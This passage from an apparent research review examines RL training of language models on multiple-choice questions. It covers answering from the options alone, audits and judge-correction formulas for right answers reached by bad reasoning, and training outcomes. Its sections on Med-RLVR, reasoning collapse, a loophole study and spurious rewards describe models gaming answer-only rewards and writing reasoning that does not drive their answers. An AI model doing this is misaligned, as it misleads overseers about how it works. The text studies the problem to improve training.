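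The three authors then read 180 chains of thought from the ARC test to find out how the models did it. Some relied on superficial cues, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, rejected false ones, noticed what several had in common, or tried to guess the question. Those guesses matched the real question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. A chain of thought is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but these passed several checks. When the authors planted obvious clues, such as a duplicated option, the models either mentioned the clue or changed their answer.

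One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

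### Hiding the right answer

Another kind of test keeps the question and replaces the right option with "none of the other answers". A model that works out the answer first should find that it isn't among the options, but one that looks for the most familiar option will choose a distractor.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers" in questions from MedQA, the medical exam questions used to train AlphaMed. A clinician confirmed that "none" was the right answer in 68 altered questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 84% on the altered versions, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. *None of the Others* (2025) reports relative drops in accuracy of 10% to 92.5% on general exam questions in English and Spanish, with some models scoring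 below chance.

When a question asks for the best treatment, the version whose correct answer is "none" takes more knowledge. A doctor can choose the best of four drugs just by comparing them, but to choose "none", the doctor has to decide that even the second-best drug is not good enough. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same, but that standard is too strict for these questions.

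Models can also be biased for or against the phrase itself. *None of the Others* suggests that some models learned during pretraining that "none" is rarely right, which would explain scores below chance. Raman and colleagues found the opposite bias in reasoning models when they hid the question stem. The models chose "none" 56% of the time, although it was right in only 25% of cases, and often treated the task as a trick question. When the question was shown, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recognised 58% of the cases in which "none" was right and rejected "none" in 94% of the others.

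Many models pick an option even when every option is wrong, if there is no "none" option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models sums such as 0 + 0 with only wrong answers, such as 1 and 4, and told them to reply with A or B. GPT-4o never objected, though it answered every question correctly when one option was right. People in a parallel study also tended to comply. The instruction partly explains this, since several models objected more often without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made models much more likely to object. Training prompts that require a boxed letter put similar pressure on a model whose own result is not among the options.

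### When elimination counts as knowledge

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger defend much of what models do with options, because recalling facts and rejecting false statements are skills that exams are meant to test and that students with partial knowledge use too. They also read what models wrote when shown the whole question. Superficial remarks, such as saying an answer looked like a textbook case, usually came after the model had solved the problem, as a final check.

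Raman et al. and Chandak et al. both start from how people use models. Raman et al. cite a count of real ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Chandak et al. add that telling a right answer from a few wrong ones is easier than producing it. On this view, even a score earned through well-informed elimination overstates what a model can do, because the user won't supply the options.

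The two views differ mainly on what a score is for. The model that chose the platypus correctly ruled out dogs, horses and whales, and an exam may fairly give it credit for that. But ruling them out doesn't help when a user asks it to name a mammal that lays eggs. Ruling out doxycycline for the pregnant patient is more useful, because it would keep a model from prescribing the drug even if nobody had listed it. Rejecting ceftriaxone because of how its name sounds doesn't help at all without the list. The second view is stronger for training, which is meant to improve what the model does later, usually without options.

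*BenchMarker* turns part of this distinction into an automatic check. It flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and their guess at the missing stem is wrong. With GPT-5 as the judge, its verdicts agreed with human labels 82% of the time. The check would flag a question if the model chose the soda can because it was the only drink, but not if the model chose it after inferring that the question was about recycling. It would also pass some questions that teach a model little, because users will never need a model to reconstruct a stem from its options.

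## Measuring how many correct answers rest on bad reasoning

A developer needs to know how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer in a particular training run, so a person or another model has to read the rollouts. The usual measure is process accuracy, the share of right answers that also have correct reasoning. The rest are false positives.

### The audit step by step

1. Draw questions at random from the training set and sample several rollouts for each, with the same prompt and the same randomness as in training.
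2. Keep the rollouts that match the key, and note how many there were for each question.
3. Have a strong model judge the reasoning in each of these rollouts against a written definition of correct reasoning.
4. Have people who know the subject judge a random share of the same rollouts without seeing the model's verdicts.
5. Correct the model's rate for the errors that the human check reveals, and report it with an interval.

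Schumann and Riezler carried out most of these steps on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions with five options. They took 200 questions, picked one correct rollout at random for each, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the reasoning. Process accuracy, the share of these rollouts with sound reasoning, was 47.0% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 81.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one, so more than half of the smaller model's correct answers came with faulty reasoning. On grade-school problems with six options, the figures were 66.0% and 90.2%.

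These numbers probably overstate how often the models reason correctly. Each question in the sample had at least 6 correct rollouts out of 32, whereas training also rewards a single correct answer to a question the model almost always gets wrong. The numbers also depend on which correct rollout is chosen. When Schumann and Riezler picked the longest one for each question instead of a random one, process accuracy on AQuA fell to 26.0% and 53.0%.

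The judge also needs a definition of bad reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, gave their human annotators four grounds for rejecting a solution: skipped essential steps, a logical error, a calculation error or a misunderstood concept. Annotators could overlook slips that didn't affect the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) drew its categories from examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 680 responses to 170 problems and drafted the categories, and experts then classified the responses and added what the draft had missed.

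Both lists come from math problems without answer options. A definition for multiple-choice questions also has to state whether a model may eliminate options, substitute them into an equation, or choose the one nearest to its own result. If it doesn't, whether these methods are accepted will depend on the judge and may vary from one rollout to the next.

### What the judge reads and where it errs

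Schumann and Riezler gave their judge the question, the right answer and the reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Giving the judge the answer saves it from having to solve the question, but may also make a weak argument look better. Human annotators needed similar help for *ProcessBench* (2024). Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions to problems of up to Olympiad difficulty, and gave them reference solutions because they hesitated so much.

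Schumann and Riezler first validated their judge on 200 solutions to grade-school problems that people had already judged. The judge agreed with people in 97% of cases. It accepted none of the 91 solutions that people had called incorrect and rejected 6 of the 109 that they had called correct. At least one of the six rejections looks justified. In that problem, a runner who needs 40 seconds for a race becomes 10% faster. The solution, like the answer key, takes 10% off the time to get 36 seconds, but a 10% higher speed gives a time of 40 ÷ 1.1, or about 36.4 seconds.

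For a second test, Schumann and Riezler took 200 of AQuA's own worked solutions and replaced one number in each with a random one. The judge accepted the original and rejected the altered version in 154 cases, accepted both in 5, and rejected both in 41. Schumann and Riezler read those 41 originals and found an error in every one. About a fifth of these solutions were therefore faulty, which makes AQuA's solutions risky to use as a reference.

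Both tests are easier than the audit. A random wrong number is easier to spot than a plausible false statement, such as the earlier claim that nitrofurantoin is the drug of choice for a kidney infection. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, was poor at detecting the false positives their annotators had found in harder mathematics. Judges have improved since, but developers still have to test each new one on the kind of reasoning it will judge.

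Human verdicts are also imperfect. Zheng and colleagues had three experts judge each solution, adding up to two more if needed for three to agree. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

### From verdicts to a rate

If a judge makes mistakes, the share of rollouts it accepts is not the process accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from medical testing. Let θ be the true process accuracy, q₁ the share of sound rollouts that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of flawed ones that it rejects. The judge then accepts a share

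p = θq₁ + (1−θ)(1−q₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The denominator is the same J used earlier to describe noisy verifiers, the acceptance rate for good rollouts minus the rate for bad ones. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 90% of good rollouts and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.6. If two models have true process accuracies of 47% and 81.5%, the judge will report about 58% and 79%. It overrates the weaker model, underrates the stronger one and shrinks the gap from 34.5 points to about 21.

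Schumann and Riezler's judge was slightly too strict on the grade-school solutions, with q₁ = 103/109 and q₀ = 1. Applying those values to AQuA raises process accuracy to 49.7% for the smaller model and 86.2% for the larger one. Lee and colleagues' formula for a 95% interval, which allows for chance in both the judged sample and the human labels, gives roughly 42% to 58% for the smaller model and 79% to 94% for the larger one. These calculations assume that the judge errs as often on AQuA as on grade-school problems, which nobody has checked.

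More verdicts from the judge can't make up for too few human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with p = 0.3, q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts. If an audit includes several rollouts per question, the interval should treat the question as the unit, because rollouts on the same question often share a fault.

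Reusing one set of human labels for several models is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the model Mistral Large to judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model and only 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. In the worse of Fiedler's two main cases, a correction that used shared labels ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. The judge assessed answers rather than reasoning, but the same risk applies to audits before and after training. Training changes how a model writes, so each version of the model needs its own human labels.

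### Share of all rollouts or share of correct ones

Some studies divide the number of false positives by the number of all rollouts, and others by the number of only those with correct answers. The second rate is more useful for training because it is the share of the reward that is undeserved. Multiplying it by accuracy gives the first rate.

The two can rank models quite differently. Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *SEABED*, tested models on questions about recordings of Southeast Asian speech, half of them multiple-choice. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether the reasoning cited evidence that was actually in the recording. The last column here is accuracy multiplied by the column before it:

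| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported, share of correct answers | Unsupported but correct, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48.8% | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 30.8% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| MERaLiON-3-10B | 28.9% | 26.1% | 7.5% |

GPT-Audio's rate of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning is only slightly higher than Gemini's when measured as a share of all answers, but nearly twice as high when measured as a share of correct answers.

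In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined Video-R1-7B, a model trained with a variant of GRPO, on the video benchmark MMVU. The reasoning was wrong but the answer right in 2.5% of all samples, and the reasoning was right but the answer wrong in 18.4%. Since the model's accuracy was 62.9%, the first group makes up about 4% of its correct answers and the second about half of its wrong ones.

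Taken literally, these counts mean that sound reasoning earned the reward 77% of the time, well below the 95% in the earlier calculations, so an answer-only check would penalize much sound reasoning. But they also imply that flawed reasoning succeeded only 12% of the time, which is worse than blind guessing among eight options. The count probably caught mainly reasoning that pointed to a different option from the one the model chose, since Huang and colleagues describe the 2.5% as both flawed and inconsistent with the answer. A bad argument that leads to the right letter, like the one about the kidneys, could then have been counted as correct reasoning.

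### Estimating whether the model can solve a question

False positives are concentrated in questions that the model rarely gets right, as Schumann and Riezler found on AQuA. The number of correct rollouts per question, which an audit records anyway, therefore helps locate them. Schumann and Riezler call a question solvable if the model's true success rate μ exceeds 1/n, the success rate of random guessing among n options. The true rate is unknown, but a few rollouts are enough to estimate the probability that it exceeds 1/n.

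They start by treating every value of μ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). If k of G rollouts are correct, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(1+k, 1+G−k), which peaks at the observed success rate and gets narrower as G grows. The probability that the question is solvable is the area under this curve to the right of 1/n.

With 3 correct rollouts out of 8, the distribution is Beta(4, 6). For a four-option question, the area above the chance rate of 0.25 is 0.834. Calculating this doesn't require an integral, because with k correct rollouts out of G, the area equals the probability that at most k of G+1 blind guesses are correct. Here, the probabilities of getting zero, one, two or three of nine guesses right add up to 0.075 + 0.225 + 0.300 + 0.234 = 0.834.

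The same formula gives these probabilities for other cases:

| Correct rollouts | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 4 of 32 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.55 | 0.996 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 12 of 32 | 0.95 | >0.999 |

With more rollouts, the estimate moves toward 0 if the success rate is clearly below chance and toward 1 if it is clearly above. More answer options lower the chance rate, so the same number of successes is stronger evidence.

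The starting assumption strongly affects the estimate when groups are small. Guessing on a four-option question produces two successes in eight on average, yet the estimate for that result is 0.60 because the uniform starting distribution puts 75% of the probability above 0.25. Guessing also produces three or more successes in eight about 32% of the time. If most questions in a dataset are far too hard for the model, it will be unable to solve many of those with three successes, despite their score of 0.83. With 32 rollouts, guessing reaches 12 successes, the same proportion, only 8% of the time.

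A model can also beat chance without reasoning well. If it eliminates options on poor grounds and is right half the time, a four-option question counts as "solvable". Conversely, a question counts as unsolvable if the model reasons soundly in 10% of its rollouts and picks a tempting wrong option in the rest. Still, for the two Llama models on AQuA, the estimate closely tracked the share of questions with at least one sound chain of thought. Schumann and Riezler went on to use the estimate as a weight in training.

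An audit can use the success counts to report process accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, since an average can hide the difference between them. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers to competition problems were false positives. The estimate was 30% for problems where only one of 256 attempts was right. These problems had no answer options to guess from.

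### Counting a success only when the reasoning is right

Researchers often measure what a model can do at its best with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K rollouts has the right answer. This is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, since blind guessing among four options reaches 99% at K = 16. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which requires a rollout to have both the right answer and correct reasoning. If c of G rollouts have the right answer and v of those also have valid reasoning, then

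- Pass@K = 1 − (G−c choose K) ÷ (G choose K), and
- CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−v choose K) ÷ (G choose K).

In the example of the pregnant patient, four of eight rollouts chose the right drug, but only one of them reasoned correctly. Pass@4 is 1 − 1/70, or 98.6%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%.

Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to address a dispute about what RLVR achieves. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on Pass@K as K grows. They concluded that the training only makes models more likely to use reasoning they already had. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on five mathematics benchmarks. On Pass@K, the base model again caught up and sometimes overtook the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to K = 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME,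 a US mathematics competition. Many of the correct answers that the base model reached only at large K on AIME had come from flawed reasoning.

The result does not extend to all five benchmarks. The difference was small on two easier ones, where the base model found correct solutions within a few tries, and there was no improvement on another, which has many physics problems. The AIME result is still notable because AIME answers are whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four letters. On multiple-choice questions, Pass@K would exaggerate a base model's ability even more.

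CoT-Pass@K depends heavily on the judge's accuracy when K is large. If 50 rollouts reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the judge has a 5% chance of mistakenly accepting each one, the probability that it accepts at least one is 92%. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of thought three times, without the answer key, and reported separate results for requiring at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be favourable. Requiring all three would reduce the 92% to below 1% if the judge's errors were independent across the three attempts. They probably aren't, because a judge that overlooks a fault once is likely to overlook it again.

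Human checks gave a similar result, though. Wang and colleagues compared Pass@N, another name for the same measure, with the accuracy of a single solution that a reward model picked from N attempts. Pass@N was much higher when only answers counted, but much of the gap disappeared once annotators removed the false positives.

### Why the rates differ so much

Published false-positive rates, meaning the share of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning, range from a few percent to over 90%. The highest comes from *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), in which a strict model critic found adequate support for the answer in only 12 of 195 solutions with correct answers.

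| Audit | Questions | False positives among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Video | About 4% |
| Rajgarhia and colleagues | Speech, three models | 8.7% to 26.1% |
| Schumann and Riezler | AQuA, two models | 18.5% and 53.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four mathematics sets, from grade school to Olympiad | 3.5% to 51.8% |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | Geometry | 93.8% |

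Difficulty explains part of the range. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the rate rises from 3.5% on the easiest set to 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% on successively harder ones. Question format also matters. In the earlier calculation, a model that reasoned soundly in 2% of its rollouts would have a process accuracy of about two thirds on a free-form question but only 7.5% on a four-option one.

Models also differ in how much they write down. Wang and colleagues found a lower false-positive rate for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a general Llama model with 70 billion, partly because the Llama model skipped steps more often. Their definition counts a skipped step as an error even if the model worked it out without writing it down.

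How a study defines bad reasoning can affect the measured rate as much as which model it tests. Rajgarhia and colleagues call an answer a "lucky guess" if the reasoning contradicts it or cites nothing from the recording, as when a model chooses purely by elimination. By this standard, 65.8% of the correct answers to questions about dialects and languages were lucky guesses, though some may have come from sensible elimination. A third category, for reasoning that mixes real evidence with unsupported leaps, made up 13.8% of GPT-Audio's correct answers. Counting those as sound raises its process accuracy from 71.3% to 85.0%.

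A more specific question can give a very different result. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models notice a flaw planted in the design of a machine-learning study. Some models chose correctly when the two versions of a study appeared in one order but not in the other, which looks like a preference for one position. A judge that knew the flaw then read the reasoning behind those correct choices, and in almost all cases the model had at least identified the relevant part of the design.

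At the other extreme, a critic can be so strict that it rarely distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. In 195 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution, the geometry critic rejected every incorrect solution and nearly every correct one, so 177 comparisons ended in a tie. Such a critic may be useful for certifying proofs, but if it were used as a reward, most right and wrong answers would score the same, and the model would learn nothing from most GRPO groups.

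## What training on multiple-choice answers does to reasoning

In theory, an answer-only reward usually favours sound reasoning, though the effect is slower when the questions are easy to guess. In some actual training runs, scores and reasoning improved together. In others, the model almost stopped reasoning, and one model lost more than half its score on a mathematics benchmark.

### Six stages in Med-RLVR

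The first detailed account comes from the Med-RLVR experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MedQA for ten passes through the data. The model was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The team used the original questions, which have more than four options, and the reward rule described earlier, which subtracts a point for a broken layout. Instead of GRPO, they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network rather than a group average.

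Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and divided the training into six stages:

1. The model ignores the layout and writes short, unstructured responses.
2. It follows the layout but becomes wordy.
3. It reasons more concisely.
4. It states the answer at once in the reasoning field, and the reasoning shrinks drastically.
5. It writes step-by-step reasoning in front of the reasoning field and puts only the answer inside.
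6. It moves the reasoning back into the field and keeps it brief, but still takes shortcuts on some questions.

In an example from the fourth stage, the question describes a man who has had itchy, watery eyes for a week. The model's entire reasoning is "The most appropriate treatment for the patient's symptoms is Ketotifen eye drops." Ketotifen is an allergy drug and a sensible choice, so the answer may not have been a guess, but the response includes no reason for choosing it.

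The reasoning in the third stage looks better than it is. In the example, a man with asthma and sudden chest pain needs a drug in addition to aspirin. The response recommends beta-blockers, then rejects propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient". It rejects three other drugs with the same phrase. It never mentions the man's asthma, which is a good reason to avoid propranolol.

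Zhang and colleagues knew of no similar behaviour in mathematics or programming and suspected that the short list of possible answers caused it. The reward may also have contributed. A long response has more chances to break the layout and lose a point, and it builds up more KL penalty because the team applied the penalty to every word.

The behaviour was hard to remove. When the team penalised early answers, the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer. Penalising wrong answers made the behaviour more common and slightly lowered accuracy. The team saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

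The trained model still scored well. It did about as well on MedQA as a copy that had learned from the same questions by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating the right answers. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, which neither model had trained on, it scored about 8 percentage points higher than the copy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had learned more robust reasoning. However, the fine-tuned copy could only name an answer, so the comparison is between a model that writes something first and one that doesn't, and it doesn't measure how much of the writing was correct.

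### Short answers in later runs

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried again to penalise the behaviour from the fourth and fifth stages. One penalty applies when the reasoning closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other when the model writes too much before the reasoning field. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and counted how often the responses broke either rule:

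| Model and test | Before training | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro Health | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, MedQA | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro Health | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but the results for Llama are mixed, and each test had only 200 questions. A more basic problem is that the same rules determined the penalty and produced the count used to measure improvement, so a model that learned to reveal its answer in wording the rules miss would appear to have improved. Two language models also graded the quality of the reasoning, but their scores were almost unrelated to each other, so they offer little independent evidence that the penalties helped.

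The report on another medical model, *Gazal-R1* (2025), describes a similar weakness. Its developers used GRPO on multiple-choice questions only and write that the model could learn to give correct answers without mastering the clinical logic. This is their impression from the outputs, and they don't give a measured rate.

Reasoning can also disappear when there are few possible answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model was trained to pick the better of two research ideas. Late in a run of about 24,000 steps, its outputs grew very long and the reward dropped. The outputs then shrank to 9 tokens (words or parts of words), just enough for the format and the answer. The reward returned to about its earlier level, so the model no longer needed written reasoning to get it.

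*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a Qwen2.5 model after about 70 steps on tasks that call for judgement. According to the paper, this happened because the model improved faster when it answered directly than when it reasoned, so training favoured short responses. A Mistral model, however, consistently gained from reasoning.

This can also happen without a list of options. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a model earned the reward on a free-form geometry problem by writing only the number 40 in a box. The researchers also trained models on one problem at a time. Among the problems that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, some improved the model's test scores, but many lowered them sharply, sometimes to below the starting level. The rare successes on such problems often came from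 shortcuts, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

Developers can keep responses long by rewarding their layout as well as the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the model reasons. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compared this combined reward with an answer-only reward on a puzzle about finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Responses quickly shortened with the answer-only reward and stayed near their original length with the combined one, but final accuracy was about the same. Nearly all the long responses contained Python code that the model never worked through to get its answer.

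### When one dataset damages mathematics

Shorter reasoning might be a welcome saving if accuracy held up. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK*, found a case where it did not. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on one dataset at a time, for 250 steps of 128 questions each, and tested every version on seven benchmarks. These are five of the results, in per cent:

| Training data | Format | MMLU | SuperGPQA | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Average of seven |
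|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2 | 25.4 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 44.75 |
| MMLU training questions | Multiple-choice | 69.8 | 27.7 | 22.0 | 5.0 | 34.78 |
| CrossThink-QA | Multiple-choice | 70.5 | 24.6 | 54.2 | 35.0 | 45.65 |
| CrossThink-Math | Free-form | 54.0 | 16.9 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 41.51 |
| NuminaMath | Free-form | 72.9 | 27.0 | 76.2 | 55.0 | 53.06 |

Training on MMLU questions lowered the model's average score by 10 points. MATH-500 and AMC23, two sets of competition mathematics problems with free-form answers, account for 88% of the total loss. The model's score fell even on MMLU's own test, but it rose on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

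The multiple-choice format can't fully explain the result, because CrossThink-QA also uses it, and training on that set raised the average slightly and improved MATH-500 by 6 points. Training on free-form questions doesn't guarantee a higher average. CrossThink-Math greatly improved mathematics but lowered the overall average, because the model got much worse in other subjects.

Akter and colleagues conclude only that MMLU questions alone are not enough for a model to generalise. The origin of the questions may matter. Language models wrote CrossThink-QA, partly from textbooks and partly to specified levels of difficulty, and its questions may require more working out. The scores do not show what went wrong in mathematics. The model may have stopped writing out its calculations, or become used to answering with a letter when the test required a number.

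Training on a blend of the two multiple-choice sets and a free-form set called Natural Reasoning avoided the damage. The blend had no dedicated mathematics data, but it raised the average score to 53.30 and the MATH-500 score to 72.2.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Response length is not a reliable measure of reasoning, because a model may leave out steps it used or write steps that don't affect its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured whether models use the reasoning they write.

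Their first measure is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut off a chain of thought after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. They then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

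The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is right. The invented argument that nitrofurantoin cures kidney infections could score well on both, since it leads clearly to one drug and the model may have relied on it. CIR also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If a model starts from a blind guess among four options and becomes 95% sure only at the last token, its CIR can't exceed about 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. On a free-form question, where the model's confidence in the answer starts near zero, the limit is about 0.85. A lower CIR on multiple-choice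 questions therefore doesn't by itself mean the reasoning is worse.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of generated puzzles and mathematics problems, none of them multiple-choice, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that required applying a series of operations to a grid, the model became more accurate, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan without the intermediate grids.

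To find out whether the reasoning had helped, the team trained a second set of models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures were below 0.15 at the end of training, the direct-answer models were about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the reasoning models were 18 points more accurate. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

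*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It also cuts reasoning short to see how early a model can earn its reward. When the training task contained a loophole, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model earned the reward earlier and earlier in its reasoning. Without a loophole, GRPO made the model depend more on its full reasoning. Training on multiple-choice questions could have either effect, depending on how easily the model can work out the answer from the options.

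Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and used explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With no explanations, reinforcement learning ended with a CIR of about 0.05, an SR below 0.1 and an accuracy of about 30%. Two explanations were enough to keep SR from collapsing, and with 64, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy generally rose with the number of explanations, up to about 63%.

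The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward, with the same weight as the answer. Rewarding one generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by repeating the question in its reasoning, but scores also improved on a stricter version of SR that removes such repetition. For multiple-choice training, this would solve only part of the problem, because a clear but wrong argument for the right option would still earn the extra reward.

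### Where scores and reasoning improved

AlphaMed is the best evidence that multiple-choice training can work. Liu and colleagues trained the final versions on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, and accuracy rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
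| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

The model saw each question only about once, so it had little chance to memorise the answer letters. The last four benchmarks also come from sources outside the training set. The reasoning did not collapse, and the model began to write numbered steps even though the reward covered only the final letter.

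The different starting points may explain why AlphaMed kept reasoning while the Med-RLVR model took shortcuts. AlphaMed began as an instruction-tuned Llama model with at least 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that a larger model or prior fine-tuning would help. Yu and colleagues found that tasks with a high CIR before training tended to have a high CIR afterwards. The Med-RLVR model also went through its questions ten times.

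The choice of training questions also affected the results. PubMedQA's training questions, which a program had generated from research abstracts, were easy from the start, and the reward levelled off after about 20 steps. Adding them to the better exam questions lowered average accuracy.

Liu and colleagues write that high benchmark scores may not reflect genuine reasoning if training on easy questions is enough to achieve them. In one experiment, they trained only on questions that the original model had answered correctly five times out of five. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the six benchmarks, the resulting model still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. All six benchmarks also list the possible answers, so a model that had become better at eliminating wrong answers would score higher too.

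Schumann and Riezler measured the accuracy of the reasoning as well as the answers. They trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AQuA with Dr. GRPO and a plain outcome reward, then tested it on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other math datasets. The last column is answer accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. These values are approximate because the process accuracies come from 200 questions per dataset.

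| Test | Answer accuracy | Process accuracy | Right answer with flawed reasoning, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9% → 58.9% | 47.0% → 63.7% | 22% → 21% |
| GSM8K | 55.6% → 77.4% | 66.0% → 71.2% | 19% → 22% |
| MATH | 45.1% → 62.5% | 45.7% → 46.3% | 24% → 34% |

On AQuA, training nearly doubled the share of all answers that were both correct and soundly reasoned, from 20% to 38%, while false positives (right answers reached through bad reasoning) hardly changed. On MATH, which has harder problems, answer accuracy rose just as much but process accuracy did not change. The model solved more problems properly, but it also produced more false positives.

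Reasoning can even improve when the score barely changes. Schumann and Riezler trained another model to identify the region where a photo was taken and tested it on guessing the year. Its accuracy was almost unchanged (42.6% compared with 41.9%), but its process accuracy rose from 48.5% to 56.8%.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score may owe little to the answer key. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on free-form mathematics with GRPO, using several rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following after 300 steps:

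| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

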